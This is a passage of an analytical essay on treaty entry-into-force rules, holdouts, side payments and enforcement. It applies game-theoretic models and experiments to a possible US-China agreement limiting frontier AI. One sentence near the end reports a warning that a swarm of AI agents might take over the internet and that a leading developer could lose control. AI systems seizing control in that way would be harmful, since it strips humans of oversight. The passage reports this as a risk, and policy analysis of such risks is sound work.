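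Russia gained a lot from this position. At talks in Marrakech in late 2001, the other countries nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests. In May 2004 the EU settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification, which followed that November. Yet Kyoto required almost nothing of Russia, because its emissions had collapsed with the Soviet economy and its target was only to stay at or below the 1990 level. The rule gave great leverage to a country that had to do little, and it let the protocol take effect without the biggest emitter.

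The Paris rule uses the same numbers but is much harder to block. It counts global emissions, so a group of states needs more than 45% of them to prevent entry into force. China had about 20% and the United States about 18%, so even together they could not have stopped it. They joined on the same day in September 2016, and the EU's ratification a month later took the total past 55%. Paris was also easier to join. Each country sets its own target, and President Obama joined without asking the Senate. The waits under the two rules differed greatly, mainly because of who held the emissions and what the treaties demanded.

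The test ban cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, all of which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors. India objected to being on the list and refused to sign, and the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. More than 170 states have ratified, but after Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, the treaty lacked ratification by nine of the 44, including the United States, China and India.

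A treaty that needs every state on a long list to ratify may never take effect, even when most of those states are keen to join. If each state has a 95% chance of ratifying, and the decisions are independent, the chance that all of them do is 90% for two states, 81% for four and only 10% for 44. Real decisions aren't independent, and some of the 44 were never close to 95%, so these figures only illustrate how the chance falls as the list grows.

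Requiring ratification by named states can work when the list is short. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, plus any 40 other signatories. All three named states wanted the treaty, and it entered into force in March 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature. France and China, which also had nuclear weapons, were not on the list and did not join until 1992.

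### Why states that plan to stay out accept the rule

It is easy to see why a state that means to join would want protection from acting alone. It is less obvious why one that hopes to free-ride would agree to a rule that makes free-riding harder. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, answer this with a model in three stages:

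1. The countries set the minimum number of members.
2. Each country decides whether to sign.
3. The countries choose their policies, such as how much to cut pollution.

Such a model is solved backward, starting with the last stage. In that stage, outsiders benefit from the members' cuts without having to match them. In the second stage, each country foresees this and would rather stay out, provided that the treaty survives. In models without a participation rule, members therefore drop out until only a few are left. A binding minimum prevents this because, when membership is exactly at the threshold, one departure ends the treaty. Members then stay as long as the treaty is better for them than no treaty.

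The countries know all this when they choose the threshold in the first stage. Even a country that expects to stay outside gains from a threshold that holds a larger group together, because it benefits from the group's cuts. All the countries can therefore agree to the rule, including those that never intend to sign. In equilibrium, some countries join the treaty, the rest stay out, and the rule holds the treaty together.

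*Links Are Not Enough* (2026) finds a similar advantage for strict rules in a model of 50 linked measures across a network of treaties. If the measures take effect only as a whole package, the participants can finance it among themselves whenever it costs less than 92% of its value. If parts can take effect separately, the gains that depend on each participant's own measures add up to only 14% of the package's value, because each measure adds little once the others are in place. The paper also gives a counterexample, an OECD instrument for updating tax treaties that applies only between pairs of countries that have both listed the treaty in question. It works without an all-or-nothing rule because the gaps it closes are local.

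The theory's weak point is the threat that the treaty will not take effect if too few states join. If one state's refusal leaves the treaty one member short, the others may well prefer a slightly smaller treaty to none. Nothing prevents them from negotiating one with a lower threshold, so a state that expects them to do so can refuse without risking having no treaty at all.

### What players do when they choose the threshold

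McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested the theory in a laboratory with twelve groups of six people, who stayed in the same groups for 20 rounds. In every round, the players first voted on how many members an agreement would need. For 60 seconds they could see one another's votes and change their own, and then the number with the most votes became the rule. Each player then made a final decision on whether to join. The screen showed how many others had joined or refused, so players knew when an agreement depended on them.

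A player earned 10 points if no agreement formed. Members paid 10 points each, and each payment gave every player in the group, member or not, about 4.5 points. A player who paid alone would lose 5.5 points. With three members, each member earned 13.5 points and each outsider earned 23.5.

The researchers ran four treatments. In two, every payment up to the sixth produced benefits, so the group earned most if everyone joined. In the other two, payments after the third produced nothing, so the best agreement had three members and three free-riders. Within each pair, one treatment gave all players the same return, and the other gave half the players 5 points per payment and the other half 4. That difference had little effect, so the table combines the two treatments in each pair. The last row is calculated from the reported earnings.

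| | Best agreement has six members | Best agreement has three members |
|---|---|---|
| Players chose the best threshold | 72% of rounds | 49% of rounds |
| Agreement then formed | 95% | 47% |
| Agreement of any size formed | 85% of rounds | 48% of rounds |
| Earnings compared with the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |
| Share of the possible gain from cooperating | 80% | 32% |

The rule worked very well when every player had to take part, but rather badly when some could free-ride. When players set the threshold at three, the agreement failed in 31 of 59 rounds. In 18 of those failures, the player who blocked it had voted for that threshold.

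Blocking lowers the player's earnings by 3.5 points, so somebody who cares only about earnings would not do it. McEvoy and colleagues explain it by a dislike of earning less than others. A member of a three-person agreement earns, on average, 6 points less than the other five players. In their model, a player will refuse to join if falling behind by one point feels at least as bad as losing about 0.6 points. Such a player might still vote for a threshold of three, hoping that others would join.

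The percentages in each column come from six groups, so they are less precise than 120 rounds would suggest. The researchers later repeated the game with players moving between groups and saw the same contrast. A bigger problem is that the software made every member pay, so the experiment tests only joining and can't show whether members would have kept their promises.

### Do negotiators choose rules that fit the treaty?

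If treaties with high thresholds had more members, the thresholds might have persuaded states to join. But negotiators who already expect wide participation can safely set a high threshold, and those who expect few states to join may set a low one so that the treaty enters into force at all. The correlation therefore would not show whether the threshold had any effect. The comparison could also be biased in the opposite direction. If Diallo is right that negotiators use strict rules where free-riding is worst, those treaties would have attracted fewer members under any rule, and the comparison would underestimate how useful strict rules are.

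The experiment has the same problem, because groups chose a threshold of six far more often when all six payments were valuable, which is also when joining paid best. The 95% success rate is therefore partly due to the game's payoffs and not only to the rule.

Gerber and colleagues avoided this by imposing the thresholds themselves. They put 196 people, most of them undergraduates, into groups of four for ten rounds. Each player had 20 points and could contribute to a common fund that returned 0.4 points to every player for each point in it. Members of an agreement had to contribute everything, and outsiders could contribute what they liked. Some groups needed all four players for an agreement and some needed three. Others needed four but could try again with a threshold of three if the first attempt failed.

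| Imposed rule | Agreements formed | With all four players | With three players | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 57% of rounds | 57% | 0% | 13.6 points |
| At least three | 44% | 9% | 35% | 9.3 points |
| All four, then at least three | 53% | 35% | 18% | 12.4 points |

Lowering the threshold made no statistically significant difference to how many agreements formed, even though it meant that no single player could block one. Contributions were clearly lowest under the weakest rule. Players were more willing to join when nobody could free-ride on them, which offset the greater risk that one refusal would block the agreement.

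The players in the third row, which bears on the worry about empty threats, knew that a refusal would lead to a second attempt with a lower threshold. As the objection predicts, they were less likely to join at first than players who had only one chance, but their contributions were not significantly lower overall. A fallback seems to make a strict rule less effective, but not useless.

A threshold of three produced an agreement 44% of the time in one experiment and 47% in the other, but the two teams interpreted these similar results differently. Gerber and colleagues were struck by how often people tolerated a free-rider, and they take the three-player agreements as evidence that few people are strongly averse to inequality. McEvoy and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, having been struck by how often people refused to tolerate one.

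Both experiments support strict rules in small groups, but neither supports a rule that requires 44 listed states to join. The games also mostly leave out differences between governments in size and in what they want. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2014) extends the theory to countries that differ, with thresholds based on either membership or contributions.

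Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. *Reaching for the Threshold* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2025) argues that minimum participation rules help multilateral treaties win ratifications because states are often unsure whether others will cooperate. This mechanism is plausible and fits the experiments. But nobody can assign rules to real treaties at random, so selection could still explain differences between treaties. Surveying negotiators, as Kesternich (2016) did with delegates to the climate talks, can help explain why they want certain rules but can't show whether a rule changed what states did.

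The timing of ratifications within a single treaty could provide better evidence. Negotiators' expectations are the same on both sides of the threshold, so they can't easily explain a sudden change in the rate at which the remaining states ratify as the treaty approaches it. However, other events could change that rate at the same time. Governments rushed to ratify the Paris Agreement in the autumn of 2016, just as it neared its threshold, partly because the US election was approaching.

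### Policies that change before a treaty is in force

States can change their policies during a long wait for a treaty to enter into force. Baccini and Urpelainen (2014), in *Before Ratification*, found that developing countries adopted emission standards for cars after signing trade agreements with developed countries but before ratifying them. They argue that a government that wants such an agreement needs approval from the other side's legislature as well as its own, and can help secure it by adopting policies that please the legislators there who could block the agreement.

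Researchers who compare a state's policies before and after ratification would miss this effect, or even count the new policies as something the state was doing anyway. The test ban may be a larger example, since almost all the named states have refrained from nuclear tests for decades without being bound by it.

The finding would matter most for an AI agreement between rivals. China could register its large computing clusters or let foreign inspectors visit one before the US Senate votes, so that senators would have more than a promise to rely on. But trade agreements offer a developing country access to a rich market, which is worth making concessions for in advance. A government that only weakly supported limiting AI would have much less reason to make the first concession.

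### Two entry rules for AI

The EU has ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, which now needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's member states. Once it has these, three months must pass, and the convention will enter into force on the first day of the following month, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. For example, if the last required ratification came on 10 January, the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

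Overheid.nl lists 15 member states among the signatories, so many combinations could meet the requirement. For example, if Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino joined as the three member states and Uruguay joined as the fourth state, the convention would enter into force without the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Japan.

A low threshold is sensible for this convention because its duties are light, and a country that protects its own citizens from abuses of AI gets most of the benefit whether or not others do the same. It also lets the convention grow sooner, because countries that took no part in the negotiations can be invited to accede only once it is in force. However, its entry into force will be very weak evidence of support among the countries that build the most advanced systems.

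A rule that brings a treaty into force once five states join would be useless for a limit on frontier AI, because the five could be small states that had never planned to do what the limit forbids. Weighting states by their share of the world's AI chips would work better, but governments would have to agree on the shares. Unlike the fixed table of 1990 emissions used for the Kyoto Protocol, a table of computing power would soon be out of date, and a state might hide some of its chips.

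Naming the United States and China is simpler, and it changes their choice. In the earlier example, each valued a joint halt at 3, both racing at 1, halting alone at 0, and racing alone at between 2 and 5. If the limit binds neither until both have ratified, a decision to ratify or refuse can't leave one halted while the other races. A government that refuses gets 1, because its rival keeps racing too. One that ratifies gets 3 if the other also ratifies and still gets 1 if it doesn't. Even a government that values racing alone at 5 would therefore do better to ratify.

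Once the limit was in force, a government that valued racing alone at more than 3 would gain by racing in secret or by withdrawing. The rule solves the problem of going first, but compliance depends on inspections. If either government doubts that inspections would work, it will not expect to get the payoff of 3, and the rule will do little to persuade it to join.

Requiring more named states to ratify would close gaps in the treaty's coverage, but each of them could hold out for concessions as Russia did. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, for example, matter for the supply of chips, and any of them could delay the treaty by ratifying last. A design like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's looks more promising, with entry into force requiring ratification by two named founders and a modest number of other states. The founders could then use export controls to bring in the chip suppliers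 without giving each of them a veto.

Delay is more dangerous for an AI agreement than it was for climate treaties. Both governments could keep racing while they waited, and whichever was ahead might delay ratifying. Even the Paris Agreement took 11 months to take effect, and by the draft agreement's estimate, a Chinese company could catch up with a paused American one in six. Treaty law allows the two governments to shorten the gap by applying the limit provisionally from the day they both sign, although the US Senate might object to being bypassed.

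An entry rule also does not normally protect members after the treaty has started. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force, unless its text provides otherwise. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Paris Agreement's only provision for ending participation is a withdrawal clause. The United States has used that clause twice, and the agreement still binds the remaining countries. Their climate cuts still have some value without the United States. But if one of the two leading AI states left a halt and resumed racing, the other, still bound by it, would have the worst outcome in the example. A frontier AI limit would therefore need to release each founder if the other left.

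## Why some states hold out

Even when an entry-into-force rule makes it safe for a government to ratify early, it can't make the government want the treaty. The United States, China and India have not ratified the nuclear test ban, although doing so would not yet bind them, because Pakistan and North Korea must also ratify before it takes effect.

A holdout is a non-party whose absence reduces what a treaty can achieve. Most non-parties are not holdouts. A limit on frontier AI would work about as well without Chad, but it would hardly work at all without the United States. Ratification data would code both countries as 0 if they stayed out, without showing why. The reason matters because an offer that persuades one holdout may not persuade another.

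### Four kinds of holdout

A free rider wants the treaty to succeed but leaves the effort to others. Few governments admit to this, so clear cases are hard to find. One is the Atlantic bluefin tuna fishery in the 1990s, when members of an international commission limited their catches to let the stock recover. Ships registered in Belize, Honduras and Panama, which were then outside the commission, caught the same fish without a quota. These fleets also depended on the commission's limits, because without them there would soon have been fewer tuna to catch.

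Other states reject the treaty's aim. When 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons in July 2017, the United States, Britain and France announced that they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to it". They argued that nuclear deterrence had kept the peace for decades, so no change to the details of the ban would have met their objection.

Sometimes a government wants to join a treaty, but domestic veto players block it. The Obama administration signed the UN convention on the rights of persons with disabilities in 2009. The convention required little of the United States, since American law had been one of its models. In December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 in favour, five votes short of the two-thirds majority required.

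A state may also hold out for better terms. The 1982 Law of the Sea convention put deep seabed mining under an international authority and obliged mining companies to share their technology. West Germany, Britain and the United States refused to sign. By late 1993, 60 states had ratified, almost all of them developing countries. A supplementary agreement in 1994 dropped the technology rule and gave industrial countries more say over the authority. Germany joined that year and Britain in 1997. The United States got most of the changes it had wanted and signed the new agreement, but it remains outside the convention because the Senate, a veto player, has never approved it.

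It can be hard to tell from outside which kind of holdout a state is. A free rider wants the treaty to survive and a state that objects to its aim does not, but both may give the same reasons in public. A bargaining state has an incentive to exaggerate its objections. In April 2004, President Putin's economic adviser compared the Kyoto Protocol to Auschwitz, which made Russia look like a state that objected to the treaty's aim, but Russia ratified it seven months later.

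This is also a problem for the statistical models. A coefficient for assistance, for example, averages over states that would join for money and states that would not join for any amount. It may be accurate for the whole sample but still predict poorly how the holdout that a treaty most needs would respond to assistance.

### Barrett's model of self-enforcing treaties

Economists have focused mostly on free riding because it can defeat a treaty even when every state shares its aim. No court can force a state to join, and members can withdraw. Barrett concludes in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that a treaty must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying than by leaving.

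In a simple version of the model, there are N identical states, and each has the payoff:

payoff = bQ − (c/2)q²

Here q is the amount of pollution the state cuts (its abatement), and Q is the total for all states. Each unit of any state's abatement is worth b to every state. A state's cost rises with the square of its own abatement, at a rate set by c.

A state outside the treaty counts only its own benefit. When it has already cut q units, cutting one more is worth b to it and costs cq, so it stops at q = b/c. The n members of a treaty choose their cuts together. One more unit is worth nb to the group, so each member cuts q = nb/c, which is n times as much as an outsider.

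The table uses b = c = 1 and ten states. With these values, each outsider cuts 1 unit. The payoff after leaving is what a state gets if the remaining members stay together and choose their best cuts again.

| Members | Cut by each member | Total cut by all ten states | Member's payoff | Its payoff if it left | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
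| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 | 31.5 |

Suppose the treaty has four members and one leaves. It lowers its abatement from 4 to 1, which saves it 7.5 in costs. The other three no longer take its benefits into account, so each lowers its abatement from 4 to 3. Total abatement falls from 22 to 16, so the state that left loses 6 in benefits and ends up 1.5 better off. If one of three members leaves, it saves 4 and loses 4, and by assumption a state with nothing to gain by leaving stays. An outsider has no reason to join the three, since its net benefit would fall from 15.5 to 14.

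For a treaty of any size, the gain from leaving is:

gain = (b²/2c)(n − 1)(n − 3)

This is negative for two members, zero for three and positive for every larger number. N does not appear in the formula, so the limit is three members whether there are ten states in the world or 190. The values of b and c don't change the limit either. If abatement becomes more valuable, members cut more, but what a state saves by leaving and what it loses by leaving grow by the same factor, so which of the two is larger doesn't change.

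A treaty among three states achieves about 12% of what full cooperation would add to all states' combined payoff when there are ten states in total, and about 0.03% when there are 190.

The result depends on how mildly the remaining members react. If the other three stopped cooperating altogether when the fourth left, the fourth would get 9.5 instead of 15.5 and would prefer to stay. But the three earn 11.5 each if they keep cooperating and only 9.5 if they stop, so the fourth has no reason to believe a threat to stop. Minimum participation rules are meant to make such a threat credible.

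### Wider treaties, lighter duties?

Real treaties are much bigger than this. Harstad reports in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that the average environmental agreement has 25 member countries, that more than three quarters have over five, and that some have well over a hundred.

The limit of three may come from the particular equations used. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that economists reached their consensus on small coalitions by studying specific examples. With other assumptions about costs, a large treaty can be stable. Barrett's later work also drops the fixed number. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998), three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, while 200 count as a small group for others.

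A simplified example shows how the number can vary so much. Suppose each of 200 states either acts, at a cost of 1, or does nothing, and each action is worth r to every state. Acting together is worthwhile for a group only if its size times r is at least 1. The smallest group that meets this condition is stable, because if one member leaves, the rest have no reason to continue.

When r is 0.4, that group has three members, and when r is 0.006, it has 167. Membership is wide when states have little to gain from cooperating. Each member of the larger treaty gains only 0.002, and even if all 200 states took part, each would gain only 0.2. When r is 0.4, each state would gain 79 from full participation, but the treaty stops at three members.

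The model's defenders can therefore answer the membership figures by pointing out that many wide treaties require little. Harstad notes, for example, that 35 countries committed under Kyoto to an average cut of 5% from 1990 levels in the first period. Most of the other parties had no target. In the model, a member is a state that cuts more than it would have done alone, so the prediction should be compared with at most 35 countries, and probably fewer, since Russia's target required almost nothing. Many treaties in the average of 25 also address problems that aren't much like Barrett's. A state that signs up to rules on hazardous waste shipments, for instance, protects its own ports whether or not others do the same.

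Repeated negotiation may also help, because real governments can respond to one another over time, whereas the states in Barrett's model decide only once. The survey by Bellelli and colleagues describes a model by Battaglini and Harstad (2016) in which countries put off investing in clean technology because negotiators would demand more of them in the next round. A long treaty removes that worry, so an important country would have a reason to join if the members would agree only to a short treaty without it. The survey also reports a finding by von Stein (2008) that flexible rules made ratification easier and softened the deterrent effect of tighter obligations, though that study covered just two climate treaties.

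Three is therefore a bad forecast of how many states will join. The warning about how much a treaty can demand of its members is harder to dismiss, because the Montreal Protocol, the best candidate for a treaty that is both nearly universal and demanding, had a trade ban, a fund for poorer members and an industry with substitutes to sell.

### Powerful holdouts

In Barrett's model, all states are the same size, and a holdout affects the others only through the abatement it doesn't carry out. A powerful holdout can also influence whether other states join and what they do as members.

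The Cartagena Protocol, on trade in living genetically modified organisms, divided the two largest Western economies. The European Union promoted it to spread the precautionary principle, under which a country may refuse an import whose safety is uncertain. The United States, a big exporter of modified maize and soya, wanted such decisions to depend on scientific evidence of harm. Schneider and Urpelainen (2013), in *Distributional Conflict Between Powerful States and International Treaty Ratification*, expected the side defending the existing rules, here the United States, to discourage other states from ratifying, and the challenger to encourage them. They found that other states' decisions did vary with their relations with the two powers and how much they depended on each.

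A country that sells its harvest to Europe has its own commercial reasons to adopt European rules, so the result does not show that Washington or Brussels applied pressure in each case. Trade dependence also did not determine every country's decision. Mexico sends most of its exports to the United States, yet it ratified in 2002, before the protocol was in force. More than 170 states are now parties, but the United States, Argentina and Canada, three of the largest growers of genetically modified crops, are not.

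The United States went further with the International Criminal Court and asked members to limit their cooperation. The court can try nationals of non-members for crimes committed on a member's territory. From 2002, the Bush administration asked governments to sign bilateral agreements promising not to hand Americans over to the court. Congress backed the request by restricting military aid to members that refused, and in July 2003 the administration suspended aid to 35 countries. By the State Department's count, more than 100 governments eventually signed.

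Kelley used this campaign in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (2007) to study whether states keep a treaty because they joined it or would have behaved the same way without it, which researchers usually can't tell from ratification records. Under the American request, governments could be penalized for keeping a commitment they had already made, and Kelley could compare their responses with their earlier positions on the court. Governments that had supported the court were more likely to refuse, and so were those that respected the rule of law at home. Some seem to have refused because they thought they should keep their word, even if they faced a penalty for it.

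The campaign put fairly modest sums at stake. Military aid mattered to many of these countries, but none risked losing an alliance or a whole industry. If the United States stayed out of an AI agreement and threatened to cut the agreement's members off from American chips, their respect for the rule of law would have to withstand much greater pressure.

Many states can join a treaty while the most important ones stay out, as happened with the nuclear ban treaty. It required 50 ratifications, which could come from any states, and entered into force in January 2021. More than 70 states have now joined, over a third of the world's total, but they include none of the nine that have nuclear weapons and no member of NATO. Nearly all of the parties had already promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, so the ban changed little for them.

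Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty hope to stigmatise the weapons over decades, as campaigners did with landmines, and it is too early to rule that out. But the treaty's membership total measures opposition to nuclear weapons among states that don't have them. No nuclear power has changed its position, even though the treaty has passed the one-third mark at which Finnemore and Sikkink thought norms might start to spread rapidly.

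### Payments and penalties

Side payments are the most obvious way to win over a holdout. In the ten-state example, a treaty with three members gives each of them 11.5. If a fourth joined, each original member would get 14, but the newcomer would lose 1.5. The three could cover that loss by paying 0.5 each and still be 2 better off. But any one of them could then leave, stop paying and get 15.5 instead of 13.5. Payments among identical states therefore work only if those who pay are committed to staying.

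Payments to holdouts work better when states differ. Rich countries cared more about the ozone layer and had more money, so they could pay poor ones to give up CFCs. Mohrenberg, Koubi and Bernauer (2016) found that states were more likely to ratify treaties with a fund, according to the survey by Bellelli and colleagues. But paying one holdout gives other states a reason to hold out too.

A holdout also has to trust that the payments will continue. Ukraine inherited nuclear weapons from the Soviet Union and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1994 in return for reactor fuel and security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. It gave up the weapons permanently, and Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. A government considering whether to dismantle an AI programme for a promise of shared benefits would face the same problem, because it could not quickly rebuild what it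 had given up.

Penalties make staying out less attractive. To hold a treaty together, they must be at least as large as what a state would gain by leaving. This minimum is highest for the widest and most demanding treaties. In the example, it is 1.5 for a treaty of four states and 31.5 for a treaty of all ten, nearly two thirds of what a member earns.

In 1996, the tuna commission called on its members to stop importing bluefin from Belize, Honduras and Panama, which were not members. Panama joined in 1998, and the other two followed in the next decade. The ban put pressure on them because Japan, a member, bought most of the catch. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban put similar pressure on outsiders because its members controlled the market that outsiders needed.

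Powerful states are harder to penalise because they can retaliate. In 2012 the European Union began charging foreign airlines for their emissions on flights to and from Europe. China held up orders for Airbus aircraft, the US Congress passed a law to shield American airlines, and the EU suspended the charge for intercontinental flights. The sanctions in the 2025 draft agreement on AI might therefore persuade many smaller states to join, but other countries could not easily use them against the agreement's two founders, the United States and China.

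Neither payments nor penalties do much to win over veto players. A payment to the US Treasury would not necessarily persuade the 34 senators who can block a treaty, and a penalty might make them more determined to refuse.

### What the United States and China have said about slowing AI

No government has yet offered the United States or China a draft agreement that would limit frontier AI, so neither has formally refused one. Their 2026 statements give some idea of how each would respond.

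In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown. President Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. At the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump said the technology had some bad elements that governments had to manage carefully, but the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not allow it, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). The next day, according to AsiaOne, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

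These statements make two different objections to regulation. The first is that it stifles a useful technology, which would still be an objection if China accepted the same rules. If the United States held out for that reason, it would be a state that rejects the aim. The second is that China would catch up, and a limit that reliably bound China would remove that objection. Trump has used both arguments, so it is hard to know what he would do if China offered to accept inspections. Even a president who wanted a treaty would need the Senate's consent, so the United States could move from one kind of holdout to another, as it did with the Law of the Sea.

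Chinese officials have been more favourable to rules in general, but they have not been more specific about a slowdown. The foreign ministry accused Amodei of "fearmongering". It had some reason for suspicion, since his essay also called for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China to keep the United States ahead. The state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

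A day after its first response, the ministry called for prompt safeguards to stop AI getting out of control and for a global framework with the United Nations as the main channel. It added that no country or company could solve the problem alone (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026).

On 8 December, a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether China would agree to a coordinated AI slowdown. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had just said that he would support a global pause if others could verify it and China took part, though he thought the chances very low, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that Beijing had noted the remarks and supported detailed exchanges on AI safety at the UN. She neither accepted nor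 rejected a slowdown in her full reply, which appears in Yicai's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026).

China's position looks most like that of a state bargaining for better terms. It wants a negotiating forum over which Washington has less control, and it objects to the chip restrictions. But a government that intended to keep racing could say the same things, because supporting a universal framework would not constrain it while the United States refuses one. A Chinese offer to open data centres to inspectors in return for access to chips would be much better evidence of bargaining, but no such offer is public.

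Neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to be in a hurry. They held no official AI talks between 2024 and Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when the two leaders agreed to restart them. American officials then hoped for a dedicated round before Xi's visit in September, but after several delays AI became one item in a meeting on trade, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press beforehand that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that the leaders could make later steps politically easier by acknowledging the risks.

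If China promoted a UN framework and the United States opposed it, third countries might divide as they did over the Cartagena Protocol. Many depend on American chips, and a growing number use cheap Chinese models. The treaty could gain many members and still not include the United States, which has the most advanced systems.

### Is a race worse than free riding?

An ordinary free rider benefits from other states' efforts without undoing them, so a small climate treaty is worth having. In the ten-state example, the three members get 11.5 each while seven states free ride. That is less than the free riders get, but more than the 9.5 each state would get with no treaty.

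In a race, however, a state that halts alone is worse off than if nobody had halted. In the earlier example of two AI powers, each state got 1 if both raced, and a state that halted alone got 0. The three members of a small climate treaty can wait for others to join them, but a government that halts alone falls further behind every month and will face growing pressure to resume.

Members of a pollution treaty can also compensate a free rider for the cost of cutting emissions, but two governments can't both hold the lead in AI. A treaty that freezes the present gap favours whoever is ahead, and one that closes it requires the leader to give up its advantage. Bessent's insistence on keeping the US lead is an objection to closing the gap, and Beijing's complaints about chip controls suggest that it would object to freezing it.

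The AI race is easier to halt by treaty in one respect, because it has two main participants. In Barrett's model, a two-party treaty is stable because either party's departure ends it. A party that resumed development could not expect its rival to remain halted after finding out.

Suppose a government in the example gets 5 a year from racing alone, 3 from a joint halt, and 1 when both sides race. Secretly breaking a joint halt then gains it 2 a year. If its rival finds out after six months and resumes racing, the government has gained 1, but from then on it is 2 a year worse off than under the halt. Its gain is gone after another six months, and its losses continue. If inspectors caught it within a month, the gain would be only about 0.17. Two governments that expected to live with the consequences for years would have good reason to keep such an agreement.

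The calculation fails if a short head start could decide the race permanently. The winner would then never suffer the later losses, and a threat to resume racing would deter nobody. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins implies this belief, which makes a halt harder to sustain than almost any environmental treaty. According to Castillo and Chan, Amodei warned in a September essay that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. But a government that took this warning seriously would value a head start much less, since the leading developer might be the first to lose control.

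## How states behave outside a treaty

How much a holdout weakens a treaty depends on what the holdout does. The United States has never ratified the nuclear test ban, but it set off no nuclear explosions in the 29 years after signing it in 1996. If every holdout behaved like that, it would matter much less which states ratified an AI agreement.

A state that has not joined a treaty has no obligation to comply with, but its conduct can still match what the treaty requires and look identical to compliance. The 1985 Helsinki Protocol required its parties to cut their emissions of sulphur, a cause of acid rain, by 30% between 1980 and 1993. Britain refused to join, yet its emissions fell by about a third over the same years, partly because it burned less coal.

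Comparing parties with non-parties is the simplest way to measure a treaty's effect, but selection effects can make a useless treaty look effective. Governments that already plan to do what a treaty requires have the least reason to stay out. If the parties behave better, the treaty may have changed their conduct, or it may only have attracted states that would have behaved well anyway.

### High compliance with undemanding treaties

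By the early 1990s, many international lawyers and political scientists had concluded that states nearly always keep their treaties, even with little enforcement. They blamed most violations on unclear texts, weak administrations or unexpected economic changes, and recommended assistance and transparency over punishment.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with treaties but disputed that compliance is a good measure of cooperation. They compared using it this way to judging school orchestras by counting their mistakes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals can still play almost without error if it switches from Mahler to something easier, such as Haydn. Governments also choose what they commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

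Their argument rests on a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. Both gain if they cut tariffs together, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so a deeper treaty needs a longer punishment to deter cheating. In their example, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even a threat to retaliate forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

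If this is right, treaties without much enforcement should mostly be shallow. Downs and colleagues found that American arms control agreements from the Cold War largely fit this prediction. The SALT II agreement of 1979 let the two superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%, close to what they already planned. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s demanded much more, and its parties broke it repeatedly. It allowed the United States to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two weighed nearly 36,000. Japan built a cruiser 20% heavier than it had announced, and the United States failed to detect most of the Japanese violations.

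START is harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, since it cut strategic warheads by 40% without strong enforcement. They reply that the Soviet collapse had changed what both sides would have done anyway. That is reasonable, but it shows a problem with their whole argument. A treaty's depth depends on what states would have done without it, which nobody can observe, so a critic can nearly always find a reason to call a treaty shallow after the fact.

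The trade evidence avoids part of this problem because it follows one policy area as the rules tightened. Under the old trade regime, a country accused of a violation could veto retaliation, and members had authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper rules in the 1990s, they made retaliation automatic unless every member objected. This suggests that governments expected deeper commitments to need more enforcement.

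### What happened when states promised open payments

The most thorough dispute about selection concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. An IMF member that accepts this article promises not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent, and the IMF neither rewards it nor punishes states that break the promise. Any change in behavior should therefore come mainly from the promise itself. In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons estimated that accepting the article made states up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, after controlling for economic conditions.

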